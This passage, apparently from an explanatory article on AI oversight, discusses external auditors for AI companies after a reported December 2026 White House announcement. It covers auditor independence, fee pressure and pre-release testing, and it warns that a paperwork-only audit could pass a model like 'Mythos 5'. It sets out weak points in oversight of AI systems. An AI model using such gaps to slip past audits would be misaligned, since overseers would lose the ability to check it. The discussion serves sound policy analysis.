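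Outside auditors could see more. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor before it knows what standard the auditor will apply.

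An auditor hired by a company also risks losing its fees, whereas METR took no payment from Anthropic. The new auditors will be more useful if they can choose some of their own tests, examine models before release and publish conclusions that the company dislikes. An auditor that only checks whether a company followed its own procedures could approve a model like Mythos 5 if the paperwork was complete.
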